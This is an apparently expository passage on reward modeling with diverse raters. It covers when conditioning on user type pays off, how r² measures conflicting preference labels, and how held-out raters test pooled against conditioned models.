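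Knowing a user's type helps only when it changes which answer the system should choose. If 95% of A and 55% of B preferred caution, the groups would differ by 40 points, as in the main example, but the cautious answer would still be the better choice for both. The gain is also limited by how many users would get a different answer. If half the users are in B and 40% of B prefers caution, the system can gain at most 0.5 × (60% − 40%) = 10 points. If B made up a tenth of the users, the limit would be 2 points, which a few wrong guesses about type could easily cancel.

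A developer can get a rough idea of how much the preference labels conflict without knowing who the raters were. Siththaranjan and colleagues use their model of reward distributions to calculate r², the share of the variation in rewards that the text explains. It was 0.89 for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but 0.53 when they mixed the two. The predicted variance alone would be harder to interpret, because its scale is arbitrary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. This rescaling does not affect r². A high r² is a good reason to keep the pooled model. A low r² could mean either that raters differ from one another or that each rater is inconsistent, and a rater input helps only with the first.

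The decisive test is to hold out some raters entirely, treat them as new users, and compare how well the pooled and conditioned models predict their choices. Two teams did this on PRISM with the same low-rank model, and one found that conditioning gained ten points while the other found that it lost half a point. The developer should also count how often the conditioned model is confident enough to reverse the pooled model's choice. If reversals are rare, a pooled model with a setting that lets users ask for blunter answers loses very little and doesn't require a record of who the raters were.
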